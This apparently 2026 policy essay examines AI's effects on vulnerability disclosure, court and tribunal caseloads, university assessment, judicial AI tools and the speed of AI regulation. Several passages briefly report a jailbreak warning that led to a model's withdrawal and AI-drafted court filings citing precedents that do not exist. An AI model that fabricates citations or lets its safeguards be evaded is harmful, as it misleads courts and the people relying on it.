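VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's reports account for only 442 CVEs, or about 0.5 per cent.

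VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. Because the total number of flaws has risen from 48,000 to 100,000, the number exploited has roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. If AI had found only obscure flaws that attackers could not use, the share would have fallen by half.

Other counts differ on the size of the increase. Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 per cent (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*). But Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that additions to CISA's list had risen by only 37 per cent while published flaws rose by 105 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the share of published flaws that were exploited fell by a third. CISA had added 217 flaws to its list by early November, far fewer than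 VulnCheck's percentage implies, so the two are measuring different things.

The increases in all three counts suggest that attackers used between a third more and twice as many flaws as the year before. None of the counts measures damage, so a flaw that attackers use once counts as much as one that lets them into thousands of companies.

### Two readings of the year

The hopeful reading is that Project Glasswing and similar efforts worked. Defenders had the best tools first, the largest companies fixed thousands of flaws before attackers used them, and the PHP teams had a patch ready when the news came out. AI became far better at breaking software, yet there was no general collapse of the internet. Talos also expects the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through the world's old code. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once people have repaired it and installed the patch,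 so a large but finite backlog would be worth clearing.

The other reading is that flaws were found faster than they were fixed. Thousands of reported flaws in open-source software have no patch, and many existing patches have not been installed. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched offers only limited protection, because attackers who search the same code with similar tools can find it too. VulnCheck noticed several cases where a project appeared to have patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that different people were finding the same flaws independently.

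Nobody knows what would have happened in 2026 without Project Glasswing, so the absence of a collapse is weak evidence that the project prevented one. Attackers may not have needed new flaws while so many old ones remained open. But these two explanations mostly apply to different organisations. The head start that the project gave defenders seems to have worked well for companies that could find a flaw, patch it and deliver the update themselves. It did much less for volunteer maintainers, or for the many owners who have to install other people's patches. The coming year should help distinguish between the explanations. If disclosures level off and the number of exploited flaws also falls, defenders will have used their time well. If exploitation keeps rising after disclosures have slowed, it will be much harder to argue that the project prevented a collapse.

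### Why software can adapt quickly, and what biology and law lack

The way people build and distribute software gave defenders several advantages in 2026. One engineer could write a patch in hours, and a company could send it to millions of computers over the internet. A few large suppliers could protect many users at once, as Cloudflare did, and researchers could warn those suppliers in private. If a patch caused trouble, staff could usually remove it or restore the old system.

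| Condition | Software | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make a repair | Hours to months | Months or years for a new drug or vaccine | Often years for a new statute |
| How the repair reaches people | Over the internet | Dose by dose, or building by building | One jurisdiction at a time |
| Private warning before attackers learn of the weakness | Usually possible | Possible, but there may be no repair to prepare | Difficult, because lawmaking is public |
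| Cost of a bad repair | An outage, usually temporary | Injury to healthy people | Lost rights or money until somebody changes the rule |

Biology most clearly lacks the first of these conditions. Even if AI designed a vaccine in days, the 90 days that Anthropic gives a software maintainer would rarely be enough to test and distribute it. Disclosure is also more dangerous without a repair, since anyone could keep exploiting a published weakness in human immunity. Screening DNA orders has more of software's advantages than a vaccine does, because suppliers can act on everyone's behalf, much as Cloudflare did.

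Legislators can sometimes write a new rule quickly, but they can't keep a loophole secret while they debate how to close it, or test the rule on a copy of society. Much of the delay is also intentional. A software company can change its program without asking each user, while a legislature is supposed to hear the people a new law would bind. Faster drafting would therefore help mainly with laws that people already agree on.

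Even in software, these conditions are sometimes missing. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026), says that about 44 per cent of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, or in tools for managing computers remotely. These systems are exposed to the internet and have wide access to the network behind them. Goettl advises organisations to find out which of these systems they have, check whether attackers can reach them, and act as soon as exploitation is confirmed. This requires staff who know their organisation's network.

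## Courts, agencies and universities facing AI-written submissions

A court can't set a lawsuit aside the way a company can sometimes postpone fixing a software flaw that attackers can't reach, and many public bodies have a legal duty to answer whoever writes to them. They could manage this because writing a claim took so much effort that many people never sent one, but AI removes most of that effort.

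### Effort as a filter

In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of submissions because of AI-written stories, and it temporarily stopped accepting new ones. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) begins with this story because the American federal courts it studies can't close to new cases. Only Congress can give those courts more permanent judges.

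The effort of writing used to limit how many people wrote. It also helped readers judge the sender, because somebody who had spent a week on a letter probably cared about the outcome and believed the claim. A long, polished letter is now much weaker evidence of either.

A person gains by filing a claim if *q* × *B* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of success, *B* is what success is worth and *c* is the cost of preparing the claim, including the person's own time. Before AI, the effort of preparing a claim kept out those that didn't meet this condition. In the table, AI cuts *c* from $800 to $80.

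| Claim | Chance of success | Worth if successful | Average value | Filed at $800? | Filed at $80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and large | 90% | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong but small | 90% | $500 | $450 | No | Yes |
| Weak but large | 5% | $10,000 | $500 | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | No | No |

The effort of preparing a submission was a poor test of its merit, because it deterred people with strong claims over small stakes as well as people with weak claims over large ones. AI has reduced that effort, so institutions now receive both kinds of claim.

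Whether people file also depends on how likely they think they are to win. According to a summary by Wolters Kluwer (2026), Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, says AI increases applications partly by lowering "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" and partly by making people more confident, because a chatbot explains the procedure and assesses their prospects. If a chatbot persuaded the person with the hopeless claim that the chance of winning was 5 per cent, the claim would seem worth $250, and that person would file too.

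### How far the numbers have risen

For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Litigants had filed another 29,323 such cases by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The caseload of Australia's Fair Work Commission has grown about as steeply, according to figures from Dynamic Business and The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. *Asking for more* reports a slower rise in the public's requests for official records from British government departments under freedom of information law.

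| Submissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer | 23,210 a year on average, 2005 to 2022 | 41,490 in 2025 |
| Applications to the Fair Work Commission | Just over 30,000 a year until about 2023 | 44,039 in the ten months to April 2026 |
| Information requests to British government departments | 38,536 in 2024 | 46,545 in 2025 |

AI is probably a major cause of the American increase. Nearly all the growth came from people who sued without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in cases such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is telling a clear story on paper, and hardly touched patent or securities cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT, so a change in one court's policy can't explain the increase.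 Shah and Levy also ran a program that detects AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, said that nothing in the labour market explained the rise in applications, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026). *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early results from the commission's own research, which suggest that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal cases use AI. But the largest jump, from just over 30,000 applications to 40,190, came in the year to June 2024. Around that time, Shah and Levy's detector flagged few American complaints, only 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 3.5 per cent from 2024. Some Australians may have taken a chatbot's advice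 and written the application themselves, which a detector would miss. Even so, AI explains the later growth better than that first jump.

The British figures fit the idea of a flood least well. *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025) reports a record 23,547 requests to all the central bodies that the government monitors between April and June 2025. *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) shows that requests in the first quarter of 2026 were 10 per cent lower than a year before. Most of that fall was at the National Archives, which had been receiving many requests for old military records. Requests to the main departments rose by only 2 per cent. Departments answered 88 per cent on time, down from 91 per cent a year earlier.

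These statistics leave out local councils and count a one-line question the same as a ten-page one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees the law, published advice in May after public bodies told it that AI was making requests more numerous and more complex. The advice, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*, describes some requests as "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands". An office can therefore have more work without receiving many more requests.

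By mid-2025 people were sending about 11,000 job applications a minute through LinkedIn, over 45 per cent more than a year earlier. A British service called Objector sells AI-drafted objections to building projects for about £45, and the councils that have to read them receive none of that money.

### Valid claims and worthless ones

AI does not seem to have produced mainly worthless lawsuits, because courts are not throwing out a much larger share of cases. Shah and Levy looked at cases involving people without lawyers that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent of them before ChatGPT and 63 per cent afterwards, while settlements rose from 20 to 23 per cent. The number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so judges dismissed two or three extra cases for every extra settlement.

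Those settlements are the best evidence that AI has helped people with claims that had merit, but some defendants may have settled only to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. An employer has to pay its own lawyers even when the claim has no merit. Lawsuits by workers without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to figures from the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips cited in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

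*The New Pro Se* compares complaints from the same period and finds a less favourable result. It flags complaints as probably AI-written if they have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of chatbots. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 per cent of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered, and their plaintiffs won no more often.

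The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints made up less than a fifth of the finished cases in *The New Pro Se*, so their higher dismissal rate raises the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's totals. Plaintiffs without lawyers also usually lost before AI. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a finding that they lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017.

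The flagged complaints also contained about 37 per cent more legal citations per thousand words than the others, yet courts dismissed more of them. A judge could once take careful citation as a sign that somebody had done the research, but some of the precedents cited in these filings don't exist. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen recent lawsuits against employers in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs for citing false or misstated precedents.

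Serial complainers don't seem to account for most of this. In 79 per cent of flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the study's sample, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The new plaintiffs are not especially poor either. The share of people without lawyers who obtained a waiver of the court fee fell from 42 to 36 per cent, so most of them paid the $405 it costs to sue in federal court. *The New Pro Se* distinguishes access to drafting from access to remedies, and argues that being heard has some value even for those who lose. That is reasonable, but a chatbot that overrates a hopeless case can also lead someone to spend $405 on it.

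Fewer British information requests seem to be frivolous than complaints about them suggest. Of the 20,592 that central bodies received in early 2026, they rejected 158 as vexatious and 50 as repeats, about 1 per cent. They granted 5,380 in full. About 2,000 needed clarification first, which is how badly written requests take up staff time. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* notes that AI may help people who used to struggle with formal letters.

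More submissions have not yet slowed American federal cases. Cases involving people without lawyers take about as long as they did before the pandemic, but each now produces an average of 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there are also more of these cases, total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. Cases in which both sides have lawyers also produce 23 per cent more entries, so lawyers are adding to the paperwork too. Shah and Levy fear an arms race in which each side files more because the other does, but no more disputes get settled.

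### Who pays for each response

An institution that can't rely on effort can put another barrier in its place, but every barrier costs somebody something.

| Response | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each person | Six grant applications a year at the US National Institutes of Health | Researchers with many good ideas, or who need several attempts |
| Fee | $405 to sue in federal court | People with small claims or little money |
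| Identity check | Confirming who sent a public comment | People without documents, or who fear reprisals |
| Declaration | Stating that AI helped and that someone checked the result | Honest applicants, and staff who enforce the rule |
| Oral examination | Asking a student to explain an essay | Examiners, and people who speak less well than they write |
| Automated sorting | Software that decides which cases staff read first | People with unusual cases that the software misreads |

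The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, introduced its cap of six applications per investigator in September 2025, after some investigators had submitted more than 40 in one round. The agency also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, but the cap is much easier to enforce because staff only have to count. However, it excludes a seventh application even if the idea is good. Caps suit grants because researchers can choose their best proposals, but they suit courts badly because people don't choose how many times an employer or landlord breaks the law.

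A filing fee can make the mix of claims worse. In the earlier example, adding a $405 fee to the $80 cost of drafting brings the total to $485. The strong small claim, worth $450 on average, is then no longer worth filing, but the weak large one, worth $500, still is. A higher fee that winners get back would work better. If it were $600, the person with the strong claim would lose $60 of it on average and would still file, while the person with the weak claim would lose $570 on average and would give up. But the person with the strong claim would need $600 upfront, so the court would still have to waive the fee for poor people, and the fee would no longer deter them from filing weak claims.

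Impersonation was a serious problem before today's AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many of those comments repeated the same wording, so officials could group them. AI can word each comment differently, which makes a campaign by a few people harder to tell from a real change in public opinion. Identity checks would stop people from commenting under false identities, but a real person could still send fifty pages.

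Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case to disclose that use, verify the content and make specific declarations (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, *Mopping up AI Slop*, 2026). Making applicants check their own work restores a little of the effort that AI removed, but a careless applicant can tick the box without checking anything, and the commission has few staff to catch it. In May, QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reported that the commission's workload had grown by 75 per cent in three years while it had to cut about 11 per cent from its budget. On those figures, the money for each unit of work would fall by almost half.

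Volunteer-run projects can stop paying for submissions. The curl project paid people who found security flaws in its data-transfer tool until January 2026. It stopped because fewer than one in 20 of the reports it received in 2025 described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven in earlier years. That removed a reason to send guesses, but also a source of income for careful researchers. Better AI may raise the share of reports that describe real flaws, since curl rejected only a little over half of the published reports from Anthropic's scanning service.

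The American data support sorting cases by difficulty more strongly than most of these barriers, because the growth is concentrated in simpler kinds of lawsuit. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of these cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, and raise the possibility of a new court that handles the simplest ones mostly with AI. Such a court would give people quicker answers, but the least experienced litigants would have the least human involvement in their cases.

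### Universities and tests that stopped measuring

Universities receive AI-written submissions from students they have already admitted, so their problem is judging what an essay shows about the student. Take-home essays used to give students practice and teachers evidence of what those students had learned, but both depended on the students doing the work.

A committee of students, faculty and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in August 2026 that AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and programming (MIT 2026). The committee concluded that problem sets, take-home exams and long written assignments have lost value for both teaching and assessment.

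The quickest fix is a supervised, in-person exam, and many MIT instructors have given such exams more weight. The committee thinks this has drawbacks. A two-hour exam can't measure whether someone can work on a difficult problem for two weeks, which is much of what employers used to learn from an MIT degree. If only the exam counts, students also have less reason to do the weekly problems, which are how they learn to pass it.

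The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and written work followed by a conversation about it. These tests are harder to fake because an examiner can ask why the student rejected another method. But they take more teaching assistants, class time and rooms, and the committee asks whether MIT should limit class sizes. In a course of 300 students, 20-minute oral exams take 100 hours of examiners' time, or 200 if two examiners attend each one. The university would save some marking time, but it can't automate most of this work without weakening the test.

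It advises against relying on programs that detect AI writing. They often miss AI use that was limited to an outline or an edit, and students can use other programs to disguise AI-written text. They may also wrongly flag work by innocent people, especially non-native English speakers. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't accept a detector's result as sufficient evidence. Shah and Levy could safely use a detector because they were estimating a share across hundreds of documents, where a few errors hardly matter, but in a disciplinary case a single error could get an innocent student expelled.

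Universities also disagree about whether to limit top grades. Harvard will cap them from autumn 2027 in response to broader concerns about grade inflation, according to Higher Ed Dive. MIT's committee advises against limits because fiercer competition would tempt more students to let AI do the work. Harvard's cap would make As rarer, but it wouldn't help determine whether students wrote their own essays.

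MIT appointed a committee in January and published its report in August, which is fast for a university, but it still had no institute-wide rules on AI in classes for the autumn, according to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026). The biologist Ran Blekhman argues that the usual sequence of task force, report, second committee and pilot takes years, while AI changes within a semester. In *Universities are failing this AI moment* (2026), Blekhman cites a survey in which 95 per cent of British undergraduates used AI but were split almost evenly on whether their university encouraged it. California State University renewed a $39 million contract to give everyone ChatGPT, while 40 per cent of its teaching staff forbid or discourage AI in class. Some variation is sensible, since a poetry seminar and a software course need different rules, but students still need to know which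 rule applies, and MIT's committee found that many didn't.

### Whether institutions should use AI themselves

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think adopting AI would be a worse mistake than falling behind. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities and a free press. They argue that such institutions last because people inside them learn from one another, take intellectual risks and challenge decisions, so that the institution can change and still keep the public's trust. In their view, AI damages this by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from each other.

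A court clerk's job illustrates all three. A clerk who drafts rulings learns how to decide cases, and sometimes points out that the judge's first idea was wrong. If software writes the draft, the clerk gets less practice, the judge starts from a finished answer, and the two have less reason to talk.

The opposing case starts from the fact that the submissions are coming anyway. Official guidance bars American federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy point out that when the number of judges is also fixed, courts have almost no way to expand to meet the demand, and they suggest relaxing the rule. In a survey reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), around 22 per cent of judges said they already used AI for their work daily or weekly. In Los Angeles, about six civil judges are testing a program, at a cost of just over $300,000, that summarises filings and drafts rulings in the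 judge's own style. They must review and edit every draft, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

The best evidence on this dispute comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course.

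Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Court records don't show each judge's output, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. In a district with a typical share of trained judges, courts resolved 1,848 (6.3 per cent) more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly, if at all. By a rough estimate, the courts saved at least $10 for each dollar spent.

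This is evidence against the claim that AI must short-circuit decisions. Training led judges to ask fewer open legal questions, where a false answer is hard to catch, and to use the assistant more for summarising and improving text they could check. But an appeal rate is an incomplete measure of justice, because people may accept a bad ruling when they can't afford to challenge it. The follow-up survey took place about three months after the launch, too soon to tell whether judges who rely on the assistant become worse at law or young lawyers learn less.

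The gain is also small compared with the rise in claims. By the backlog formula, 6.3 per cent more capacity can greatly shorten waits at a court that is only just falling behind. The Fair Work Commission, with over 70 per cent more work, would need a gain more than 11 times as large to keep up. Only some judges in each Pakistani district had the assistant, and newer models may help more. But so far AI has increased submissions to institutions far more than any trial has shown it increasing their capacity to decide them.

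There is more support for Hartzog and Silbey's fear of isolation at MIT, where fewer students now come to office hours or join online discussions, and instructors report fewer study groups. Some instructors were considering using AI agents as research assistants in place of undergraduates, which would save money but remove the training that produces the next generation of researchers. Much of this damage, however, came from students' own use of AI, and a university would still suffer it if it refused to adopt AI itself. An overloaded institution also loses expertise and deliberation even if it doesn't use AI, because an official with twice as many files has less time to think about each one, talk to colleagues or train a newcomer.

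The harm therefore depends a good deal on which task the institution hands over. In India, a shortage of stenographers forces many judges to write records by hand. Adalat AI, a legal technology organisation, automates this work in more than 4,000 courtrooms, and researchers are planning a statewide randomised trial after a pilot in 80 of them, according to J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*. Taking dictation doesn't make anyone a better judge, so automating it puts little expertise at risk. Judges could spend the time saved on hearings, where they meet the people whose cases they decide, or the courts could use all of it to get through more files.

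## How quickly laws and governments have responded

Courts and universities can change many of their own procedures, but only a government can oblige an AI company to test a model before releasing it. In four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepted that governments often have good reason to move slowly because they hold grave powers, but in June 2026 he feared that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

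### Testing AI models like aircraft

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make AI companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says it was too early for stricter rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good a model could be at finding software flaws. He now wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

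Under Amodei's proposal, any company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would measure four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

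Amodei heads Anthropic, which would be governed by these rules and plans to spend substantial sums promoting them. The rules could hurt Anthropic, since a regulator might block its models. They could also help it, because a large company can afford tests that a small rival can't, and competitors could no longer save money by skipping safeguards that Anthropic already pays for. Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason for somebody else to choose the threshold and the tests, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

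Anthropic's experience shows how a fixed list of rules can go wrong. Amodei writes that when the company commits to rigid safety requirements for future models, the ones that matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, which is why Collingridge's dilemma worries Amodei too.

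### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball made the case against early regulation in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, before he joined OpenAI. He said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive," responding after the public becomes concerned. Ball thinks legislators need to be much surer about the future than people betting their own money, because legislators impose their guesses on millions of others.

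Ball's main fear is that a bad early rule would be hard to remove. For example, legislators worried about AI escaping control might pass rules that only the largest companies can satisfy. If the real danger turned out to be the power of those companies, the rules would already have driven out the open-weight competitors that might have limited that power. He also expects interest groups to use AI regulation to protect jobs, and cites laws that block AI mental health services as an example.

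He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and biosecurity, where the threats are well defined and specific technical solutions exist, and for transparency rules, which would help in almost any future. He thinks government is best suited to handle catastrophic risks, because insurance and markets handle very unlikely disasters badly. His position is closer to Amodei's than it first appears. Both men supported transparency laws in 2025 and are open to private testers that the government oversees.

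They disagree more about what to regulate. Ball thinks AI products change too often for a regulator to approve them one at a time. He would supervise AI companies as governments supervise banks, by examining how the whole business manages risk. He would select those companies based on how much they spend on research and development, which they track carefully because it is tax-deductible, instead of the computing power behind each model.

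Waiting for visible harm before passing a law works badly for a deliberate epidemic, because no later law can undo the damage. Ball's exceptions therefore matter as much as his general rule.

### Europe's slow law and quick ban

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force more than three years later, in August 2024, with its duties set to begin in stages. The most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies originally had until August 2026 to comply with many of them. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.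 One reason for the delay was that technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

The one advantage of the slowness was that it gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI by its use and had no chapter on such models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added the chapter during the negotiations.

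The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it came into force in July 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026), just over a year after the amendment was proposed.

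The ban was easier to pass than the high-risk duties because the harm is easy to describe, the victims are identifiable, few people defend the apps, and legislators had an existing law to amend. But an app called DeepNude was already making such images in 2019. The ban came quickly once the EU took up the amendment, but more than seven years after the first widely known harm.

### American statutes and orders

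American states have passed laws faster than the EU, though their laws require less. In February 2024, California legislators introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires transparency and took effect in January 2026. Ball opposed the first bill but supported the second, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Amodei says Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. In June, Amodei was still asking for a federal standard.

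The White House moved much faster. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that he had postponed a ceremony in May while members of the administration disagreed about how far to go. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for early access to new models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The legal publication Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

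Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. Under export law, giving a foreign citizen controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. A company with millions of users can't easily check each user's nationality, which may explain why Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

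Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government's decision was apparently triggered by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had neither run a formal test nor agreed what would make a model too dangerous to release. Customers had already begun to rely on the models when the government acted.

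The legal basis was also weak. A Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the department could have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Other companies soon felt the same pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The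 Information reported.

| Response | Time taken | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 months | European Parliament and member states |
| EU high-risk duties, from proposal to application | 79 months for some, 87 for others | The same, twice |
| EU ban on nudification apps, from proposed amendment to application | Just over 12 months | European Parliament and member states |
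| California transparency, from first bill to law in effect | 23 months | State legislature and governor |
| Federal framework for early access, from order to reported completion | About 2 months | President and agencies, with companies formally free to refuse |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Within 10 days of the order on early access | Commerce Department |

In these cases, governments acted fastest when the fewest people had to agree. Legislatures take longer partly because opponents can study a bill, object to it and win changes. Nobody outside the government had that chance before the June withdrawal. If the jailbreak was dangerous, three years of debate would have been useless, but the public still can't judge whether 19 days without the models prevented any harm.

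Voluntary testing is an option between a statute and an emergency order. In May, Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggested that companies could agree to share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, according to the James Madison Institute. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test them, as it had done for Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. This needs no new law, so it can start immediately, but companies can also withdraw whenever they choose.

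### Talks between the United States and China

Rules in one country have little effect on models built in another, and the two countries with the strongest AI industries have only begun to discuss shared rules. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

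The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons at least appeared in an official American summary. Leaders can make an unwritten promise within a day, but neither side can easily show that the other has broken it. The incident channel may be more useful because officials can use it without first settling what every guardrail means.

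China can act quickly at home. Nagar and Eaves note that it passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, well before many other countries, but that officials often applied them poorly. A government that adopts rules early can therefore look better prepared than it is.

### How much AI changes while a law is being made

If an ability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months, the ability grows by a factor of

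2^(*L*/*d*)

before the law takes effect. A three-year law and a six-month doubling time allow six doublings, so the ability grows 64-fold.

| Time to make the law | Doubling every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 months (the EU's 2026 amendment) | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 23 months (California) | 10 times | 14 times | 54 times |
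| 36 months | 35 times | 64 times | 512 times |

Doubling the delay squares the growth factor, so with a doubling time of six months, a law that took six years to pass would arrive after growth by a factor of 4,096. A legislature that wants to act before growth exceeds a factor of four has to finish within two doublings, which is eight months if the doubling time is four months. The EU's amendment took about eight months.

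The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, an AI evaluation group that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at four months.

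METR updated its plot on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR needed harder tasks because the old ones could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

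### Why longer tasks do not mean equally greater danger

A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, because the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score them. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026), in a January post by one of the researchers behind the measure, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world was about two minutes.

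Some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the time horizon does not double the work people can hand over, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Hospitals and courts can tolerate fewer errors than a hacker can, so they gain less from a longer horizon than one would expect from the increase alone.

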